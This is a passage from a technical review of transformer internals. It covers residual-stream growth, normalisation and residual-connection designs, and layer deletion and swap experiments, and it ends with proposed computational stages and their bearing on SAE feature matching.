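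Much of LayerNorm Scaling's benefit is available without restraining the growth of the trained model's stream. Sun and colleagues tested scaled initialisation, which makes some of the weights smaller at the start of training and then lets them change freely. It achieved 71% of LayerNorm Scaling's reduction in perplexity at 130M parameters and 60% at 250M. But the variance of the last layer's output in the 130M model still rose to about 175, as in the standard model, while LayerNorm Scaling kept it near 25.

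Models also learn to partly undo the scaling when their parameters allow it. *LayerRoPE* examined a 24-layer, 1.3B model in which the fixed factor falls to 0.20 by the last layer. The learned normalisation gains grew to compensate, and the overall scale of the attention input never fell below about 0.75 of its first-layer value.

### Controlling the size of each write

Peri-LN normalises a sublayer's output as well as its input:

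$$h' = h + \text{Norm}_{\text{out}}\big(f(\text{Norm}_{\text{in}}(h))\big)$$

The outer normalisation prevents a sublayer from writing more to the residual stream just because its weights are larger. However, the normalisation also has learned gains, and in a 1.3B model in *LayerRoPE* these increased with depth, by up to about threefold. Figliolia and Millidge argue that such gains let late layers keep their influence only by making the stream grow faster.

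Their norm-agnostic network instead ties the size of each write to the current length of the stream. It stores the stream as a direction h̄ and a scale ρ, and updates it as

$$h' = \rho\,(\bar h + \alpha\, m\, u)$$

Here u is the sublayer's output with the part parallel to the stream removed and the rest rescaled to the length of h̄. α is learned for each layer, while m depends on the token and lies between 0 and 1. Since u is perpendicular to h̄, the write turns the stream by the angle arctan(αm) and lengthens it by a factor of √(1 + α²m²).

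Figliolia and Millidge trained models with 18 to 40 layers on 50 billion tokens each. Every model had about 900 million parameters, with 150 million active for each token. The norm-agnostic models had a lower loss than the standard ones at every depth, and the gap was wider in deeper models. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, going from 18 to 40 layers raised accuracy from 50.8% to 51.5% in the standard models and from 51.7% to 53.4% in the norm-agnostic ones.

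The late layers also rotated the stream about as much as the early ones, and the total rotation grew roughly in proportion to depth. The design makes this easier but doesn't force it. α started at 1/√ℓ, which favours early layers, and training evened out the average value of αm. This is good evidence that late layers make larger changes, but larger changes aren't necessarily more useful. The design also changes several things at once, including the gate m and the removal of parallel writes, so the lower loss can't be attributed to any one of them.

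The design also does not protect early writes. If αm is 0.3 in every layer, the stream lengthens by 4.4% per layer, almost exactly the rate in GPT-2 XL, and a write keeps only 27% of its original share after 30 layers. The norm in the 18-layer model was about 120 times smaller than in the standard model, but a smaller norm does not by itself reduce dilution, which depends on the size of later writes relative to the stream.

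### More growth and a lower loss

*LayerRoPE* takes the opposite approach and lets the stream grow more. It replaces the separate gains of each layer with one shared vector γ, adjusted for depth, and applies such gains to both the input and the output of each sublayer:

$$\gamma_\ell = e^{a}\,(\ell + 1)^{b}\, R_\ell\, \gamma$$

The numbers a and b are learned, and R_ℓ is a rotation that depends on the layer index ℓ, which starts at 0. In a trained 1.3B model, the multipliers shrink the inputs to later layers and enlarge their outputs. The output multiplier grows 6- to 25-fold from the first layer to the last. The stream's final variance is four times that of the standard model and 14 times that of the model with LayerNorm Scaling.

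The paper compares these designs at 6.7 billion parameters, after 11.7 billion tokens at the same peak learning rate:

| Design | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 2.545 |
| Peri-LN | 2.514 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 2.464 |
| LayerRoPE | 2.377 |

Both methods meant to restrain growth improve on the standard model, but the method that increases growth improves on it most. It also had the lowest loss in models of 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with the learning rate tuned separately for each design. Growth itself is therefore not what keeps the loss from falling further.

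A test of extreme depth supports the same conclusion. In models only 128 dimensions wide, Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the best learning rate for each depth, while LayerRoPE kept improving almost steadily up to 512 layers. If growth were the main obstacle to depth, restraining it should have helped most in the deepest models.

These results fit better with the explanation that training became steadier, since LayerRoPE made the loss 3 to 10 times less sensitive to the learning rate. They also fit the idea that late layers need large writes, since LayerRoPE gives them larger ones. The paper doesn't remove layers or test which early writes remain in use, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Larger late writes dilute earlier ones faster, but this evidently didn't prevent a low loss.

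### Direct access to earlier writes

Hyper-connections widen the residual stream into several parallel streams. If the columns of H are the streams, one sublayer's update is

$$H' = H A + f(H a)\, b^{\top}$$

The vector a sets how much the sublayer reads from each stream, b sets how much it writes to each, and the matrix A mixes the streams. With two streams, layer 3 could write to the first and layers 4 through 29 could write to the second. Layer 30 could then read layer 3's write undiluted from the first stream. A later version, mHC, constrains the mixing so that it preserves the size of the signal.

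Attention Residuals, from the Kimi Team, go further and keep every write separate. With v₀ for the starting vector and v₁, v₂, … for the writes, sublayer l reads

$$h_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i\to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to l} = \frac{\exp\big(w_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j<l} \exp\big(w_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

where w_l is a learned vector. A write can have a weight of 0.01 in one sublayer and 0.5 in a much later one, so its share no longer has to shrink with depth. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the problem this solves as one of addressing, since a layer in a standard model can't select the output of layer 3 on its own, although it can still read a direction that later writes leave clear.

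The Kimi Team compared several designs in a 16-layer model with 436 million active parameters, trained on 87.9 billion tokens. Each layer has two sublayers, so there are 32 writes.

| What a sublayer reads | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard sum of all earlier writes | 1.766 |
| All earlier writes, with fixed learned weights (DenseFormer) | 1.767 |
| The last eight writes and the starting vector | 1.764 |
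| All earlier writes, with Attention Residuals' weights made independent of the input | 1.749 |
| Several streams (mHC) | 1.747 |
| All earlier writes, with full Attention Residuals | 1.737 |

The most revealing result is in the third row, where each sublayer reads only the starting vector and the writes from roughly the last four layers, yet the loss is slightly lower than the standard model's. A model trained this way must write information again to keep it available for longer. GPT-2 XL did badly when experimenters imposed a similar limit after training, but it had learned to rely on older writes. A model can therefore reach an ordinary loss without keeping every write in the stream.

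Access to all the writes lowers the loss by a further 0.027, almost the whole advantage of Attention Residuals. This is the best evidence here that distant writes contain something useful that a model can't get as easily by other means. But it doesn't fully rule out the gradient explanation, because every link to an early write also carries gradients straight back to the layer that made it. Training with the distant links but blocking the gradients through them could separate the two explanations. The two designs with fixed weights also differ by 0.018, so access alone doesn't determine the loss.

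The learned weights show how much the model uses this access. Most sublayers give the most weight to the write just before them. The starting vector keeps a noticeable weight throughout, especially in attention sublayers, and a few layers also give weight to much earlier writes. So late layers use some early information when they can select it, but they mostly read recent writes. The weights are only a rough guide, because the writes differ in length and a small weight on a long write can matter more than a large weight on a short one.

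*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that the largest weight falls to about 0.2 in the deep layers of a 0.6B model with 28 layers, and calls this nearly uniform. But uniform weights over 28 sources would be below 0.04. The paper also describes Attention Residuals as choosing among running sums, which become more similar with depth, whereas the Kimi Team's equations use separate writes. The paper's result may therefore not apply to the original design.

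For large models, the Kimi Team adds up the writes within each block of layers and applies the weights to the block sums. They trained a model this way with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It matched or beat the standard version on all 15 benchmarks. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the score rose from 36.9% to 44.4%. The sizes of the layers' outputs stayed bounded, and the gradients became more even across layers. Because these two changes happened together, we can't tell from the gains at this scale which of them matters.

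### Matching features in these models

These experiments measured loss, weights and the effects of layers, not SAE latents, so their implications for feature matching are predictions. LayerNorm Scaling, Peri-LN and LayerRoPE keep a single additive stream, so comparing directions between layers makes as much sense as it does in a standard transformer. If dilution makes SAEs drop early features, SAEs trained on a model with LayerNorm Scaling should keep those features for more layers than SAEs trained on an otherwise identical standard model.

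Gemma 2, a widely studied model, already has a design of this kind. It normalises both the input and the output of its sublayers, as *LayerRoPE* notes for the 9B version. This might help explain why Gemma 2 2B has far fewer unmatched latents in its later layers than GPT-2 Small, but the random seed that the Gemma SAEs share might also help explain it.

Attention Residuals would require a different kind of flow graph. A feature could be strong in the input to layer 5, nearly absent at layer 12 and strong again at layer 20 without any layer erasing or recomputing it. Matching only adjacent layers would wrongly classify it as newborn at layer 20. The graph would have to link each latent to all earlier writes and use the learned weights to show which ones the layer read.

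The Kimi Team also let 16 groups of coordinates choose their sources separately, which raised the loss of the block version from 1.746 to 1.752. They conclude that when a layer's output is relevant, it is relevant as a whole. This doesn't necessarily hold for features, because one feature can be spread over all 16 groups. With hyper-connections, a feature can also move between streams while keeping its direction, so an SAE trained on only one stream could stop detecting a feature that the model still has.

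## What happens when a layer is deleted or swapped with its neighbour?

Researchers can delete a layer or swap two layers to test how much later layers depend on what earlier layers write. They tried both methods on image classifiers before language models.

### Paths through a residual network

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks in which each block adds its output to a running total, as a transformer layer does. With y₀ for the input and f₁ and f₂ for two blocks, the output is

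$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

With two blocks joined by additive connections, the input can reach the output through neither block, through either one alone, or through both, which makes four paths. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths. Deleting a block removes the half of the paths that go through it. A network without additive connections has only one path, so deleting any block breaks it.

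Veit and colleagues' experiments matched this account. In a conventional 15-layer network, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting one block made no noticeable difference, apart from modest losses at the few blocks that shrink the image. The error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted or shuffled, and was still only about 20% after ten deletions, which leave about one in a thousand of the network's paths intact.

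"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" concluded that the paths through a residual network, each using some blocks and skipping the rest, act like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose results are combined. It also concluded that most of these paths are fairly shallow. But the paths aren't separate predictors, because the second block, f₂, reads the sum of the input y₀ and the first block's output f₁(y₀), and its response generally can't be divided into one part for each. Counting paths also implies that every block matters equally, since deleting any block removes half of them, but in transformers some blocks matter more than others.

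### The two interventions

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped whole layers of language models without any retraining. Suppose a model runs its five layers in the order 1-2-3-4-5. Swapping layer 3 with its neighbour gives 1-2-4-3-5, and deleting layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5. If h is the stream after layer 2, and w₃(h) is everything layer 3 writes when it reads h, then layer 5 receives

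$$\text{normal:} \quad h + w_3(h) + w_4\big(h + w_3(h)\big)$$

$$\text{deletion:} \quad h + w_4(h)$$

$$\text{swap:} \quad h + w_4(h) + w_3\big(h + w_4(h)\big)$$

Deleting layer 3 removes its write, w₃(h), and also changes what layer 4 reads. Swapping layers 3 and 4 keeps both writes, but layer 4 now runs first, so it can't read layer 3's write. If neither layer's write depends on the other's, the swap has no effect, but deleting layer 3 still removes w₃(h).

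Two layers can depend on each other even if swapping them does no harm. If each layer doubles the strength of a feature that starts at 1, the result is 4 in either order, but the second layer writes twice as much as it would without the first.

Three of the quantities that Lad and colleagues recorded describe the change in the next-token prediction. One is the KL divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones q,

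$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Another is how often the most likely token stays the same. The third is the entropy, −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Here is an example with invented probabilities for a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Prediction | Probabilities | KL divergence | Same top token? | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
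| Original | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Less certain | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes | +0.14 |
| Different top token | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.21 | No | +0.14 |
| Confidently different | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 2.72 | No | −0.61 |

Entropy shows whether a damaged model has become uncertain or has settled on a wrong token, which the other two measures can't distinguish.

### Fragile ends and a robust middle

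The 2025 version of the study covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Lad and colleagues tested them on one million tokens from the Pile and report that they kept 72–95% of their original top-token accuracy after a layer was deleted or swapped with its neighbour. This range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The predictions then had very high entropy, so the models had become uncertain rather than fixed on one token.

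Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some Pythia models, while the GPT-2 models' predictions stayed largely the same. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, and swaps did less than deletions. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the layers' operations can run in either order, though they say the idea needs further experiments.

They also compared what layers write before and after a swap in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. In general, a layer's write stayed similar to its normal write. But in roughly the first half of the model, the write of an MLP moved one place earlier was even more similar to the normal write of the MLP it replaced. This similarity dropped sharply around the middle. The writes of later MLPs stayed similar to their normal writes, which were nearly perpendicular to their neighbours'.

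Lad and colleagues interpret the early pattern as evidence that neighbouring layers refine the same features step by step. The general shrinking that Dam and Gopalakrishnan found in MLPs offers a less interesting explanation. If every MLP subtracts part of what it reads, two MLPs that read the same stream will write similar vectors even if their other computations differ.

### Reversing, repeating and running layers in parallel

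In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes, mainly to Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. They compare the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes. The table lists their variants from most to least harmful by average or median benchmark score, using a five-layer model to illustrate them.

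| Variant | Layers that run |
|---|---|
| Repeat the centre layer | 1-3-3-3-5 |
| Skip the middle | 1-5 |
| Run the middle in parallel and average the results | 1-(2, 3, 4)-5 |
| Reverse the middle | 1-4-3-2-5 |
| Put the middle in random order | 1-3-4-2-5, for example |
| Run the middle in parallel, three times over | 1-(2, 3, 4)-(2, 3, 4)-(2, 3, 4)-5 |

Reversing the order of the middle layers did less damage than skipping them, so they still contribute something useful when their inputs come from the wrong layers. Repeating the centre layer was by far the worst, so the middle layers don't all do the same thing. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that repetition pushed the residual stream away from the vectors that the middle layers normally share, whereas skipping didn't.

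They suggest that looping the parallel layers helps because some layers can contribute only after others have. But averaging the outputs of M layers that read the same stream also shrinks each layer's write to 1/M of its size, so about M loops are needed to add the usual amount. This simpler effect would explain why the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers.

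The results carried over to Mistral 7B, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order.

### Tasks that need more of the layers

Average scores hide large differences between tasks. In most of these variants, scores fell fastest on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and science exam questions (ARC). One example suggests that arithmetic is the weak point. When asked for the total cost of some clothes, Llama 2 7B with layers run in parallel set up the right calculation but worked out 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50.

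The measured effect of deleting a layer also depends on how the task is scored. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. When the researchers only compared the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, deleting the earliest layers caused most of the loss in performance. When the models had to write out an answer, deleting middle and late layers also caused substantial losses.

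Deleting a single layer was sometimes enough to do serious damage. On GSM8K, deleting layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B caused some of the largest losses, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points. Layer 35 is the last layer, so its importance fits Lad and colleagues' finding that models are fragile at both ends, but layers 6 and 23 are well inside the model.

Deleting layers does more damage when a model gives longer answers. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned the layers that seemed to matter least from two models that reason at length before answering. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined slowly as they removed more layers. Its score on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, collapsed after one deletion and was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. In a separate test with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning,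 Qwen3-8B still benefited from thinking longer after losing one layer, but not after losing two or three, so the damage from a single deletion seems to depend on the test conditions. The other model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile and often fell into loops, such as repeating that 17 divides a certain number.

At least two things could explain why reasoning suffers most. Small errors may accumulate over a long answer. If a pruned model makes a fatal mistake on one token in a thousand, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without one, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. Alternatively, a single step of reasoning may depend more on the exact sequence of layers than ordinary prediction does.

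The arithmetic error supports the second explanation, because the model failed on one short multiplication. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) also reports that pruning damages arithmetic and the ability to keep track of parentheses. However, Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more of their layers for harder maths problems or questions with more steps, or carry out later steps of a calculation in later layers. A layer may therefore be essential for arithmetic without being part of a long chain in which each layer depends on the previous one's result.

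Retraining a pruned model helps only partly. Wang, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on up to 10,000 reasoning examples, but this didn't restore the benefit of longer reasoning. Minitron, another pruned model, still had deficits in reasoning and arithmetic after nearly 100 billion tokens of further training, according to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*.

### Redundant by which test?

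People often call two layers redundant without specifying how they tested it. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes four tests. For layers 3 and 4 of the five-layer model, they are:

- Interchange: run 1-2-4-3-5. For neighbouring layers, this is the swap that Lad and colleagues used.
- Replacement: copy one layer's weights into the other's place, giving 1-2-4-4-5 or 1-2-3-3-5. Garcia measures both and uses the worse result.
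- Deletion: run 1-2-4-5 or 1-2-3-5.
- Averaging: combine the two sets of weights into one.

The same pair of layers can seem interchangeable in one test but not in another. In GPT-2 Medium, replacement made little difference for layers 4 and 5, with a KL divergence of 0.036, and deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1%. But merging the two layers by averaging their weights raised perplexity by 677%. Two layers can evidently do similar work with weights so different that a layer built from their average can't do the work of either.

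In Qwen3-8B, swapping layers 25 and 26 gave a KL divergence of 0.056, while replacement gave 0.334. Of the 102 pairs Garcia tested, 18 had a divergence below 0.10 with swapping and none did with replacement. Garcia then used each test to choose layers to delete. The table shows how much perplexity on encyclopedia text rose after the deletions.

| Model | Test used to choose layers | One layer deleted | Three deleted | Five deleted |
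|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Interchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 116.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Interchange | 9.2% | 40.3% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Replacement | 9.2% | 39.1% | 84.7% |

The choice of test made a large difference for Qwen but none for Llama, even though interchange also gave lower divergences than replacement on every neighbouring pair in Llama. Even for Qwen, interchange isn't clearly the better guide. It found the safest layers to delete, but replacement ranked the whole set better. In a smaller experiment, Garcia compared the scores of many pairs with how much deleting a layer actually harmed the model, and the rank correlation was 0.784 for replacement and 0.624 for interchange.

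Being able to swap two layers doesn't guarantee that either can be safely deleted. If each layer doubles a feature, swapping them changes nothing, but deleting one halves the result. Garcia argues that if two layers can be swapped, each must contribute almost independently of the other, so deleting the weaker one should do little harm. Garcia also says that this link between swapping and safe deletion is empirical and has no formal guarantee.

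The gap between the two tests grows during training. In Pythia 1.4B, replacement caused more divergence on average than interchange, by 0.034 before training and by 0.403 at the end. Layers thus become harder to substitute for one another, while their order matters much less.

### Why do models tolerate a missing layer?

Three explanations are common, and they aren't mutually exclusive. They make different predictions about what happens after a deletion.

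| Explanation | What later layers write | Effect of deleting a second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: another layer writes the same features anyway | Much the same as before | Far more damage if the second layer held the other copy |
| Self-repair: later layers make up for the loss | Something closer to the missing write | Far more damage if the second layer did the repairing |
| Small updates: one layer changes the stream very little | Much the same as before | The two losses roughly add up |

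We can roughly check the last column against Garcia's results for GPT-2 Medium. Deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. If the increases in loss were additive, deleting all three would raise perplexity by 18.0%, but the actual increase was 22.3%. So most of the damage is what we would expect from small, separate updates, and the rest comes from some interaction between the layers.

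Comparisons between models of different sizes also suggest that each layer makes a small update. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that Llama 2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers lost similar amounts of performance when the same percentage of their layers was missing, so an average layer matters less in the largest model than in the smallest. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual streams of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model made the same changes in smaller steps.

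Small updates can't fully explain why models tolerate a deleted layer, because skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B often changes what later layers write a lot. Some of those changes may be self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda found for single attention heads. One could measure the contribution of self-repair by deleting a layer while holding all later writes at their normal values. If this did more damage than an ordinary deletion, later layers must compensate during an ordinary deletion.

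The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee this tolerance either. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) ran similar tests on six transformers that make predictions from tables of data, and found them more sensitive to swaps than language models are. They also trained a model that runs a single layer repeatedly, and it performed about as well as a six-layer model. The severe damage from repeating a layer in Llama 2 therefore comes from how that model was trained, not from repetition itself.

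### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

Deleting a layer removes what it adds to the residual stream, which may give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The resulting errors can occur even if the layer added no useful information. Suppose a layer adds (10, 1) for one kind of token and (10, −1) for another. Only the second number distinguishes the tokens, but deletion also removes the constant 10, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its average of (10, 0), would remove only the information that distinguishes the tokens.

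Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation because it keeps deletions comparable with swaps. They acknowledge that deleting the first layer gives the rest of the model unusual inputs, so the catastrophic result there reflects both this disruption and the loss of the layer's own computation. Swaps may do less damage than deletions partly because they keep later inputs closer to normal, since both swapped layers still write to the residual stream before the next layer reads it.

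The objection is weaker against the results for middle layers. If a model predicts well despite unfamiliar inputs, its predictions evidently didn't depend much on what the deleted layer wrote.

### What this implies for features

A middle layer that still works after a swap must mostly read directions that were already in the residual stream before its neighbour ran. This fits the evidence that many features keep roughly the same direction for several layers. It also suggests that few predictions depend on one layer writing a feature and the next layer reading it. The swap doesn't test connections between layers further apart, because a feature written one layer late is still available to all later layers.

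Deleting a layer may do little harm because the features it writes add little to existing ones, because other layers also supply them, or because they are irrelevant to most of the predictions in the test. An average SAE latent in the Pythia-160M dictionaries of Droste and colleagues is active on about 0.3% of tokens. If deleting a layer destroyed one such feature and changed the top token every time it should have been active, agreement with the original model would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points. A layer can therefore seem dispensable on a million tokens of ordinary text and still be the only source of many rare features.

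## Do transformers compute in stages?

Removing a middle layer from a language model harms its performance far less than removing the first layer. To explain this, Lad and colleagues propose that the model computes in four stages, with layers at different depths doing different kinds of work. Under a rival view, called iterative inference, all layers do much the same work, each nudging the residual stream towards a better prediction of the next token.

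One reason to suspect stages comes from comparing whole layers. Lad and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high if tokens that lie close together after one layer also lie close together after another. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, the layers formed blocks of high similarity. But CKA can also change when a layer merely stretches some dimensions, as Balef and colleagues point out, so the edge of a block needn't mark a change in the kind of work. The four stages have more specific signatures:

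| Stage | Proposed work | Signature | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens; severe damage from deletions and swaps | First few layers |
| Feature engineering | Builds features from context | Probes improve while the logit lens stays uncertain | Up to the middle |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons become common; the logit lens approaches the final output | Middle to 85–90% |
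| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely tokens and obsolete features | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; MLP writes are longest | Last 10% or so |

### From tokens to words

Joining the tokens of a word requires attention heads that copy information from nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues found such heads using sequences of 16 tokens, some of which ended in a four-token word such as "refurbishments". In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 in layer 2 attended from the last token of the word to the earlier ones, most strongly to the first, but showed no such pattern on random tokens. They also measured how much attention goes to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens, and found that heads in early layers strongly favour nearby tokens and that later heads do so less.

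The damage from deleting and swapping layers is a less useful signature. The catastrophic cases involve the first layer, which Lad and colleagues regard as an extension of the token embedding rather than a normal layer, so these cases are weak evidence about the layers that join tokens.

### Features before predictions

In the second stage, the model supposedly works out what words mean in context but doesn't yet use this to predict the next token. To test the first part, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. To test the second part, they applied the logit lens after every layer. The entropy of its predictions stayed high until about the middle and then declined steadily.

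The gap between the probe and the lens may have a simpler explanation. A probe is trained separately on each layer, while the logit lens always uses the final output matrix. If an early layer stored a prediction in directions that later layers convert into their final form, the lens would not detect it. Balef and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in their six models for tabular data. Decoders they trained separately for each layer did well in early layers where the original decoder did not.

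The first half of a language model may therefore make progress on its prediction even when the logit lens shows high entropy. A tuned lens would be a fairer test because it adapts to each layer.

### Prediction neurons and the "-ing" probes

The third stage has its own type of MLP neuron, the prediction neuron, which sharply raises the logits of a few tokens, whereas a suppression neuron lowers them. Lad and colleagues identify both types by their direct effects on the logits, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

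Across the 16 models, prediction neurons start to appear around the middle layers and are most common at about 85% of depth. They then become rarer as suppression neurons replace them. The logit lens output approaches the final prediction fastest in the layers where prediction neurons become more common. The two types appear in the same order in all the models, but their density varies greatly. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, 5 to 8 times the density in GPT-2.

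This way of counting has the same weakness as the logit lens. A neuron in layer 5 might promote "Paris" by writing a feature that layer 15 turns into that token. Its direct effect on the logits would be small, so it wouldn't be counted. The rise around the middle may partly show where the model's directions begin to line up with the output matrix.

To test whether these neurons work together, Lad and colleagues used linear probes to predict from the neurons' activations whether the next token ends in "-ing". They took 24-token passages, half of them ending in such a token, and recorded the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons at the second-to-last token. Some probes used a single neuron, and others used the k neurons that did best individually.

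The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that suppression neurons are most active when a token they suppress is likely to come next. Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than single-neuron probes and sometimes better than the model.

Lad and colleagues see this as support for ensembling, in which many weak signals add up to a good prediction. For example, if three independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. But almost any group of partly independent signals would show such a gain, and the paper reports no comparison with random neurons or with neurons from earlier layers.

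The probe also has an advantage over the model because it only has to predict whether the next word ends in "-ing". If the model gives "running", "walking" and "jumping" 20% each and "the" 25%, its top prediction doesn't end in "-ing", even though 60% of its probability is on words that do. The probes show only that the neurons carry the information. Testing whether the model's prediction depends on those neurons would require ablating them.

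### Sharpening at the end

In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, entropy generally falls, and MLP outputs reach their largest norm in all 16 models. The large norms are weak evidence of a separate stage, because the norm of the whole residual stream grows with depth in most models.

Lad and colleagues tested the idea more directly by running each of five consecutive layers twice, as in 4-5-5-6-6-7-7-8-8-9-9-10. Repeating blocks in the second half of a model consistently lowered the entropy of its final prediction. Repeating layers 80–90% of the way through the model also improved benchmark scores.

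However, a prediction can get sharper even if nothing is removed. If a late layer strengthens the leading candidates, running it twice strengthens them twice. For example, raising the logits of two candidates from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 increases the leader's probability from 73% to 88%. One could separate the two explanations by ablating only the suppression neurons in the repeated layers and checking whether the entropy still falls.

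### Three stages instead of four

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) bases its account on a single event, the appearance of a massive activation at the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. It divides the model into mixing (roughly the first 20% of layers), compression (20–85%) and refinement (85–100%).

One measure of mixing is the entropy of attention weights, which is high when a head gathers information from many tokens. Average entropy stays above 0.7 in early layers and drops sharply when the massive activation appears. Many heads then attend mainly to the first token, which has become an attention sink. The values they read there are close to zero, so these heads write almost nothing.

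This broad early attention is compatible with the preference for nearby tokens that Lad and colleagues found. A head that gives half its weight to the five nearest of 100 tokens and spreads the rest evenly still has 82% of the maximum attention entropy. Attention sinks might explain why attention becomes less local with depth, because weight on the first token leaves less for nearby tokens.

The measure of compression uses a matrix with one row for each token's vector:

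$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The σ's are the matrix's singular values, and p_j is the share of its total squared length along its j-th main direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one very long row must lower this entropy. With M for the first token's squared norm and R for the sum of the others' squared norms,

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

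where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first.

A set of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has an entropy of 4.6. If the first vector becomes 310 times as long, like the first token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy falls to 0.01, although the other 99 vectors haven't changed. Compression in this sense can therefore happen without any loss of features at other tokens.

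An ablation in Llama 3 8B confirms that the drop in entropy and the attention sinks depend on what the first layer's MLP writes to the first token. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed that output, the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the share of heads that use the token as a sink fell from at least 85% to zero.

Refinement begins when the other tokens' norms grow, reducing the ratio of the first token's norm to theirs from over 1,000 to under 10. Many heads also start to attend to the current token or the one just before it.

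The two accounts agree best near the end of the model, because refinement begins at about the depth where prediction neurons peak. They agree only loosely at the start. The massive activation first appears at layer 5 of 24 in Pythia 410M, but it is present in nearly all layers of Llama 3 8B, so mixing is very brief in that model.

The accounts differ on whether there is a stage boundary in the middle of the network. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't place one there, because the massive activation doesn't change abruptly. Yet in the larger models they tested, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stays flat until 40–60% of depth and then rises sharply. They measured this with the logit lens, so it doesn't independently confirm the midpoint boundary that Lad and colleagues saw with the same tool. Layer-skipping tests by Csordás and colleagues are better support because they show a change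 around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B without using the lens.

### Do SAE features divide the same way?

Laptev and colleagues also see three parts in how the origins of latents change with depth. The breaks come after layers 5 and 15 in Gemma 2 2B and after layers 8 and 16 in Llama 3.1 8B. Balagansky and colleagues found that the descriptions of matched latents in Gemma start to agree only after about layer 10. The table converts these layers into percentages of each model's depth.

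| Evidence | Model | Early break | Middle break | Late break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron types and logit lens | 16 models | First few layers | About 50% | 85–90% |
| Massive activation at the first token | Several models | Up to 20% | – | 85% |
| Origins of latents | Gemma 2 2B | 23% | 62% | – |
| Origins of latents | Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 53% | – |
| Descriptions of matched latents | Gemma 2 2B | – | About 40% | – |

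The early and middle breaks appear at similar depths across the rows, but that could easily be coincidence. A break placed at random has a 60% chance of falling within ten percentage points of 20%, 50% or 85% depth. The latents also show no clear break near 85%, where the other two accounts agree most closely.

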